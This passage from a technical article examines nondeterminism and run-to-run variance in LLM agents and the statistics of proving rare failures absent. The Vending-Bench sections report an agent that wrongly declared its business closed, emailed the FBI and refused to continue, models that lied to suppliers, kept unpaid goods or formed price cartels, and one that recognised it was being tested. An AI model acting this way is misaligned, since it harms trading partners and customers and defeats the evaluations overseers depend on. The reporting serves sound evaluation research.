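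In 2026 several groups found methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at normal speed, then recheck them in blocks of a fixed size and rewrite from the first mismatch. Only requests that need repeatable answers are rechecked. Zhao and colleagues add dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model is writing, and process each prompt separately. This produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though it wastes a lot of work when few requests are active. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs differ because the server switches between kernels. By fixing the choice in advance, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese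 model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead throughout training and use.

These features are still optional. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the mode as off by default, and vLLM labels its version a beta. Both programs serve models that developers run themselves. Developers whose agents use a commercial model through an API can turn on such a mode only if the provider offers it.

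The modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' scores stayed identical to the last bit when the server processed the same text in different ways. The table gives the number of matches for vLLM with FlashAttention 3, one of its attention kernels.

| Model and mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Text written, then read back | Stored calculations reused |
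|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

The mode worked perfectly on Llama and poorly on Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models. A mismatch in the scores usually leaves the text unchanged, but it can change it. The fourth column matters to anyone who restarts an agent from a saved trajectory, because the server then processes all at once the text that the model originally wrote token by token. Qin and colleagues' own server passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, and they verified its design with proof-checking software. It is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

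### What a developer gains from determinism

The main benefit of determinism is that developers can reproduce a failure. Suppose an agent places an absurd order in one run in 1,000. Without determinism, a developer needs about 2,300 more runs for a 90% chance of seeing it again. With a deterministic server, the original inputs and a recording of the tools' replies, one run is enough. The developer can then look for the cause, for example by correcting a misleading product label and running the agent again. One such rerun proves little, because any edit to the text can also shift near-ties later on, so the absurd order might disappear for reasons unrelated to the label. Trying the edit with many different seeds is safer.

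Tests also become repeatable, so if the output changes after a software update, the developer knows that the update caused the change, not server traffic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds that banks, hospitals and law firms may have to reproduce an exact response for an audit.

Sampling at a higher temperature can also be repeatable, because SGLang and vLLM both accept a seed with each request. A tester can run an agent with seeds 1 to 1,000, get 1,000 draws from its outcome distribution, and replay any of them. This is usually better than testing at temperature 0, which gives only one draw and may not match the settings that customers will use.

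Zhao and colleagues' version of the guarantee applies only if the hardware, software versions, number format and number of GPUs all stay the same. Changing the hardware alone can break it. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications in LayerCast on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, none gave the same bits on all three. Cooper and colleagues' own kernels gave the same bits on all three for all seven multiplications, but those kernels cover only part of the model.

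### Why the tail remains

Making an agent deterministic does not eliminate rare failures. With temperature 0, a deterministic server and tools that always give the same replies, the chance $q(c)$ that a run on input $c$ fails is either 0 or 1, but the developer still doesn't know which inputs fail.

Making an agent deterministic can make its failures harder to find. Suppose a tester has 20 wordings of a request and runs each one 100 times. If the agent samples and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, whatever the wording, the 2,000 runs have about an 86% chance of showing at least one failure. If instead the agent is deterministic and always fails on one wording in 1,000, the average failure rate in use is the same, but the 2,000 runs contain only 20 different results, and the chance of seeing a failure is about 2%. To reach 86%, the tester would need 2,000 different wordings.

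Even a very small change to a prompt makes it a different input, which can change the output. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, where the outputs would otherwise have matched. They had to fix the date to get a fair comparison, but the inputs of an agent in use can't be fixed this way. The café's agent received a new time, stock level and bank balance every time it ran, so it probably never received exactly the same input twice. A deterministic server would have let Andon Labs replay the napkin order but would not have made such orders any rarer.

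Ordinary testing is also weakest on unusual inputs because, as Atil and colleagues point out, testers concentrate on common ones. If a model is deterministic, a common input that passed once will pass again in the same conditions, but the tester still doesn't know how the model will handle a rare, untested input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further, opposing deterministic inference as a goal and favouring variation in a model's outputs.

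Determinism helps most when the list of possible inputs is short and fixed. If an agent only processes 40 standard forms, with no dates or prices in them, a developer can test each form once and know what the agent will do until something in the system changes. But if the developer misses a mistake, the agent will repeat it every time it processes that form. Suppose a company sends the same form to identical agents at 5,000 branches. If the agents sample and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistakenly ordering 200 printers, about five will make the mistake. If they are deterministic, either all 5,000 will make it or none will.

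## What happens when the same agent repeats the same task

Most agents in use are not deterministic, so the direct way to learn how much one varies is to give it the same task several times and compare the runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus did this with SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems from their temperature comparison. In each problem, an agent has to fix a reported fault in an open-source program, and automated tests check the fix. The researchers combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations and ran each configuration ten times on all 500 problems, which produced 60,000 trajectories containing 1.88 million tool calls.

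### How much a score changes between runs

Developers usually run an agent once per problem and report the percentage it solved. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated that test ten times, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 31.6% of the problems in its worst run and 37.0% in its best. Someone who saw only those two scores would probably think the developer had improved the agent.

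Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. In all six comparisons, their standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the model's recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes the scores vary more.

One reason is that runs diverge almost immediately. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. For Devstral-2, it was 115 at temperature 0.2 and 212 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delays the split by a sentence or two, but all of these positions are in the first 1% of the trajectory.

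The total score is much steadier than the results on individual problems. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 34.9% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or about eight problems. It would be natural to conclude that it solves nearly the same problems every time. But let $p_i$ be its chance of solving problem $i$. If the problems are independent, the variance of the score over $N$ problems is

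$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

and two runs get different results on problem $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that this probability averages about 22%, so roughly 110 of the 500 problems change from solved to unsolved, or the other way, between one run and the next. Most of these changes cancel out in the total. They don't cancel out for a user who has only one problem to solve.

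Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two agents whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, each agent needs about

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where the two $z$ values depend on how often the tester is willing to see a difference that isn't there or miss one that is. With the usual choices (5% and 20%) and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes nine runs per agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

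### pass@k and pass^k

For $k$ attempts at the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can discard the failed attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. A company with a customer-service agent can't show each customer the best of several attempts, so pass^k is usually more relevant.

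Suppose a tester runs a task $m$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. The standard estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and the tester averages them over all tasks. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs, and the estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

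Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail each task, and it rises as the failures concentrate in fewer tasks.

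Two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested show the same effect.

| Agent, with R2E-Gym | Single run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 59.3% | 11.6% |

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview have practically equal single-run scores, but Devstral-2 solves more of the problems at least once in five attempts, while DeepSWE-preview solves more of them every time. Both are far more consistent than an agent with a 35% chance on every problem, which would solve only 0.5% of them in all five attempts (pass^5). *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites tau-bench results for GPT-4o that show similar consistency. GPT-4o's pass rate was 60% for one attempt and 25% for eight in a row, whereas pass^8 would have been below 2% if every task had had a 60% chance of success.

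These measures are not much use for rare, harmful actions. An agent that places an absurd order in one run in 1,000 has a pass^8 of 99.2% if the grader marks those runs as failures, and a higher score if it doesn't. SWE-bench's tests check only the repaired program, so an agent could fix the fault, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

### Which parts of a run vary

A tester has to compare the tool calls to see what the agent does differently from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing them about a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same request, so the environment added no variation.

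For each pair of runs, Yagubyan measured tool-sequence similarity and argument consistency. Tool-sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency compares the details of the calls at each step, such as the recipient or the date. It divides the number of details the two calls share by the number of distinct details in both calls. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69, so the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but often filled in the details differently.

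The true gap is probably smaller. If one run makes an extra call near the beginning, all its later calls are shifted one step relative to the other run's. This lowers tool-sequence similarity only slightly but can reduce argument consistency to almost zero, because calls to different tools count as having no arguments in common.

Argument consistency was lower on vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" (0.52) than on more specific tasks (0.72). Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the tasks in the hardest group needed only about three tool calls on average, so few differences could have started much later. If an agent works for 200 steps, monitoring only the first two would probably miss many differences.

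Yagubyan then checked whether inconsistent agents made more mistakes. Where tool sequences were similar, 90.2% of runs completed the task correctly, compared with 61.2% where they were less similar. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments, such as different search terms, date formats and message wordings, is benign.

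This may be true of these office tasks, but it would be a dangerous rule for a purchasing agent, because an order quantity is an argument in the tool call. None of the ten tools could buy anything. Those with side effects sent emails, created calendar events and saved notes, and different wording in these is usually harmless.

The measure also counts only exact matches, so a harmless difference can lower the score as much as a costly one. Suppose an order has three arguments: the product, the quantity and the supplier. If one run orders 2 printers and another orders 200 from the same supplier, the calls share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. They also score 0.5 if both order 2 from that supplier, but the product is "printer" in one call and "Printer" in the other.

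Average argument consistency can make the more dangerous agent look better. Over ten runs, an agent that orders 2 printers nine times and 200 once scores 0.90, while an agent that always orders 2 but capitalises the product name in half of its runs scores 0.72. A tester concerned about money should ignore capitalisation and compare the quantities by cost.

The statistical evidence also gives only limited support for calling variation in arguments "benign". The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12 (p = 0.31), so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.34. That range includes 0.32, the correlation for tool sequences, which Yagubyan considers a good predictor of success.

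### Disagreement as a warning sign

If an agent acts differently each time it gets the same task, that could be a sign of uncertainty about what to do. Mehta tested this with four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, read them and give an answer. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question contained an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions.

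Depending on the model, agents answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Difficulty explains much of this gap, since a hard question can make an agent both vary its approach between runs and get the answer wrong. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5. There was no gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got nearly all of them right.

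If disagreement between runs is used only as a warning, it doesn't matter much whether difficulty is the underlying cause. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the best measure of disagreement is higher for the wrong one about 62% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's stated confidence worked much worse. On 100 questions and three of the models, it scored 48% to 55% by the same standard, while disagreement between runs scored 65% to 74%.

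Mehta also tried using disagreement between runs to improve accuracy. Taking the majority answer from three runs per question improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88% for three of the models, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro improved by just one point.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took a consistent route to an answer that the grader marked wrong. Some of those answers were correct but worded differently from the official one. Mehta estimates that this explains about 30% of the cases among the hardest questions.

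A developer could use this method on a purchasing agent by running each test scenario five times and reading the transcripts wherever the quantities differ. This would help find unstable decisions with modest effort, but it would miss an agent that consistently buys too much, as the Stockholm café's agent may have done.

In Mehta's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro at first gave identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs, although the temperature was 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set top-p below 1, after which the model took an average of 3.2 different sequences per question. Other testers could easily miss this problem and wrongly conclude that the agent is very consistent.

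### A simulated year with a vending machine

Errors have more time to develop in a long task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business with $500 in starting cash and a $2 daily fee. They had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs, each lasting up to 2,000 messages and using around 25 million tokens.

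In these results from February 2025, performance varied widely between runs, though all the models tested are now far behind the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run and failed within a few days in the other four. The one person who tried the task made $844.

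Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run is probably the one that ended with $476, since the agent reported that balance. The agent assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the rules and expected to be shut down after ten days without sales. It announced that the business was closed, noticed that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. It then refused to continue, saying the business no longer existed.

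According to Backlund and Petersson, the failures usually started with the same misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods could arrive later in the day. Waiting would have solved the problem. The runs differed in whether the agent made this mistake and in what it did next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI, while o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and stayed stuck for about 1,300 messages.

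A full context window does not seem to explain the breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models there was almost no correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped (0.17). GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. These results count slightly against Andon Labs' explanation for the café's bulk orders, although Backlund and Petersson measured when sales stopped, a different problem from buying too much.

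Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI.

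Andon Labs does not define the ± figures on the leaderboard, but they are small enough to rule out a collapse in any of GPT-6 Astra's five runs. If one run had ended with about $500, the standard error of the average would have been at least $3,750, and the standard deviation even larger. The best agents have therefore become much more reliable at this task since 2025. However, an agent with a 20% chance of collapsing would still complete five runs without a collapse about a third of the time. Small differences between models also mean little. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, far less than either model's ± figure. In Mehta's data, picking one run per question put the four models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

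The score also doesn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs each of three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, the second-highest result, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. In a version of the test where several agents compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Six cartels in six games would be very unlikely if Opus 5 rarely colluded, so a few runs were enough to reveal the tendency in this case.

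新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were set up to test it, and its orders were all too small for wholesale prices. It isn't clear whether the suspicion caused the small orders. If it did, even thousands of runs of this test could underestimate how often the same agent would place a bulk order in a real shop.

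### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The Opus 5 cartels repeated in every game, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's letter to the FBI came in one run of five. Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the bias–variance decomposition. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

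Take two agents that should each order 2 printers. One always orders 20. The other orders 2 in 99% of runs and 200 in the remaining 1%.

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders 20 | 324 | 0 | 324 | 0% |
| Orders 200 once in 100 runs | 4 | 388 | 392 | 99% |

The errors are similar in size on this scale, but one is much easier to catch in testing. A single run exposes the agent that always orders 20, while the other agent has a 90% chance of getting through ten runs without a mistake.

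In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the long answers, although these were about as accurate as the short ones.

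Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or increased with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal as AI takes on harder tasks.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, asks the reader to imagine a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the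 paper's conclusion. Even comparing runs on the same question leaves the cause uncertain, since an agent may write more because it has already gone wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the paper groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

There is a simple mathematical reason to be careful with the share. If a task has only two results, pass and fail, and the agent passes with probability $p$, then its average squared error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The share due to variance is

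$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

so for a single pass-or-fail task it equals the success rate. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a share of 99.9%, whatever the cause of the failure. A high share therefore can't show that a rare failure is a meaningless accident. An agent that deliberately did something harmful in one run out of 1,000 would get the same figure.

One possible remedy for variance is to sample again. An agent could draft each large order three times and place it only if the drafts agree, which applies Mehta's filter to actions. If the "200" is an unlucky draw with a 0.1% chance, three independent drafts would agree on it about once in a billion times. But the check would probably not catch a "200" that follows from an earlier misreading, because all three drafts would share that misreading.

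### How rare a failure these experiments can reveal

Repeated runs measure typical variation well. Ten runs show how much a score varies, where trajectories diverge, and which tasks the agent sometimes fails. But *n* runs are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs much less often than once in *n* runs. The table gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once.

| Runs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
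|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Vending-Bench) | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 (Bjarnason, Yagubyan and Mehta, per task) | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 (Hägele, per question) | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 5,000 (Bjarnason, all tasks together) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.3% |

The last row applies only to failures that could happen on any task. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the wrong file on every task, Bjarnason and colleagues' 5,000 runs per configuration would almost certainly contain an example. They graded the runs only by whether the repaired program passed its tests, so somebody would still have to look for the deletion. If it could happen only on one particular problem, it would have had ten chances to occur.

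More runs would make rare failures easier to find, but long tasks are expensive to repeat. In September 2026 Andon Labs put the cost of one simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would cost about $310,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $2.4 million with GPT-6 Astra.

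## What a number of clean test runs can prove

Suppose a developer runs a purchasing agent 1,000 times and never sees an absurd order. An agent that never fails would produce this result, but an agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs would also produce it about 61% of the time. A clean test can rule out high failure rates but not low ones, and the more runs it includes, the lower the rates it can rule out.

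### The rule of three

If runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to exclude every rate at which a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so the boundary is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand clean runs exclude failure rates above about 0.3%.

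The rule of three became popular in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication and might conclude that it never happens. The paper applies the rule to samples of more than 30; for smaller ones, the exact solution, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, is better. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, 20 trials without an error give an exact upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule of three would give 15%.

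| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) |
| 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The rows for 520 and 2,100 come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which examined eight sets of test questions for language models, most of them about safety. The sets ranged from 250 to 2,100 questions, so none could exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000.

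The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test.

If the test shows failures, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. It is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. One failure therefore raises the number of runs needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. A developer who changes the agent to fix the failure has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

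Agents that meet the requirement can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed maximum, has only a 37% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 284,000.

A small clean test also does little to distinguish a safer agent from a riskier one. Kaur compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate have fallen by only 23%. A regulator who is initially undecided and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay would want those odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 clean trials. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it takes only 915. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures, and that developers should say which failure rates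 their tests can exclude.

### Why the usual error bar fails

Most published error bars use a different method. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. For a test with $n$ pass-or-fail questions and an observed success rate $\hat p$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. An agent that passes 90 of 100 runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An agent that passes all 100 has a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

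Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results with a known success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely before testing. After 100 clean runs, the usual formula would give an upper limit of 0% on the failure rate. The one-sided upper limits are 2.6% by the Wilson method, 2.9% by the Bayesian one and 3.0% by the exact one, so the choice among these three hardly matters.

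### From test runs to a year of use

Doing about 30,000 runs takes a lot of tokens if each run is long. One run of the original Vending-Bench used around 25 million tokens, so 30,000 would use about 750 billion. That is about 29 times the 25.58 billion tokens that Bjarnason and colleagues used for their 60,000 coding runs.

The number of runs needed depends on what counts as a trial. If the target is one absurd order in 10,000, and each run simulates a year with 300 orders, 100 runs contain 30,000 orders and use only 2.5 billion tokens. But the orders in one run share a memory, so if one early note affects all 300, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 30,000.

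Developers' reports often leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The model gave a worrying response to four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not per response.

Small rates matter more once an agent is in constant use. An agent that makes 30 purchasing decisions a day makes 10,950 in a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one failure is

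$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}950} \approx 66.5\%$$

After 30,000 clean test decisions, a developer with 1,000 such agents could still have up to about 1,100 failures a year. The true figure could be much lower, but the test can't show that it is.

A developer could instead start from the result they want, such as less than a 5% chance of any failure in $N$ decisions. The failure rate per decision must then be below about $0.051/N$. Since $n$ clean trials exclude rates above $3/n$, the test needs about $58N$ clean trials. That is about 640,000 trials for one agent's year of use and about 640 million for 1,000 agents. Some sampling methods need far fewer runs, but simple counting needs a test much longer than the period of use.

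### When the size of the error matters

Counting failures doesn't distinguish an order for 300 gloves from an order for 300,000. Averaging the quantities ordered can hide rare large orders. If 99.9% of an agent's orders are for 200 gloves and 0.1% are for 3,000, the mean is 202.8, but there is a 98% chance that twenty trials include no large order and average exactly 200.

Two other measures describe the tail better. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the smallest quantity that at least a share $\alpha$ of orders do not exceed. The 99% quantile here is 200, because more than 99% of orders are for 200 gloves. Expected shortfall is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of orders:

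$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du$$

where $q_u$ is the quantile at level $u$. The worst 1% of orders consists of the 0.1% that are for 3,000 gloves and another 0.9% that are for 200, so their average is 480. The table shows what happens if the rare order is a hundred times larger.

| Rare order (0.1%) | Mean | 99% quantile | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 gloves | 202.8 | 200 | 480 |
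| 300,000 gloves | 499.8 | 200 | 30,180 |

The quantile is the same in both rows, which makes it a poor measure for anyone who has to pay for the gloves. Expected shortfall reflects the size of the rare order but is hard to estimate. With 1,000 runs, a tester would estimate it by averaging the ten largest orders. There is a 37% chance that none of the runs contains a large order, in which case the estimate is 200 in both rows.

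The rule of three also applies to quantities. After 299 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future orders will be larger than the largest one so far. This holds for any distribution, but it gives no limit on how much larger those orders could be.

### Runs that fail together

All these calculations assume independent runs. Tests of agents often break this assumption because many runs share a task, a product listing or a supplier's website.

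Suppose one supplier page in 1,000 is confusing enough that the agent always orders too much from it. A tester who runs the agent 300 times on each of 100 pages has 30,000 runs, but has a 90% chance of never using a confusing page. The tester should therefore apply the rule of three to the 100 pages, and can exclude only rates of confusing pages above 3%.

In most tests the dependence is only partial. Statisticians measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. Then

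$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that every run of a task gives the same result, and an ICC of 0 means that runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. With $m$ runs per task, $n$ total runs estimate the average about as precisely as $n/(1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC})$ independent runs.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools such as web search. The ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. By the formula above, 64 runs of one question are worth only about 1.3 to 3.2 independent runs for estimating the average success rate. The variance of that average over $k$ questions with $m$ runs each is

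$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

so for a fixed total number of runs, it is better to use more questions and repeat each one less. If the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, 100 questions with four runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than ten questions with 40 runs each.

Similar questions can be as much of a problem as repeated ones. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, greedy decoding eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

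A low ICC doesn't reliably indicate an unreliable agent when failures are rare, although Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as a sign of one. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others has an ICC of 1. Their average failure rates are the same, and many users would prefer the first agent. The ICC is more useful for deciding whether to look for failures with more repeats or with more tasks. But after a clean test, the variance between tasks and the variance between repeats are both zero, so the ICC is undefined and the tester has to judge from other evidence how strongly the runs depend on each other.

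### Unfamiliar inputs and mistaken graders

A clean test also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a share $w$ of real inputs is of a kind that the test never included, the failure rate in use could be as high as

$$(1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w$$

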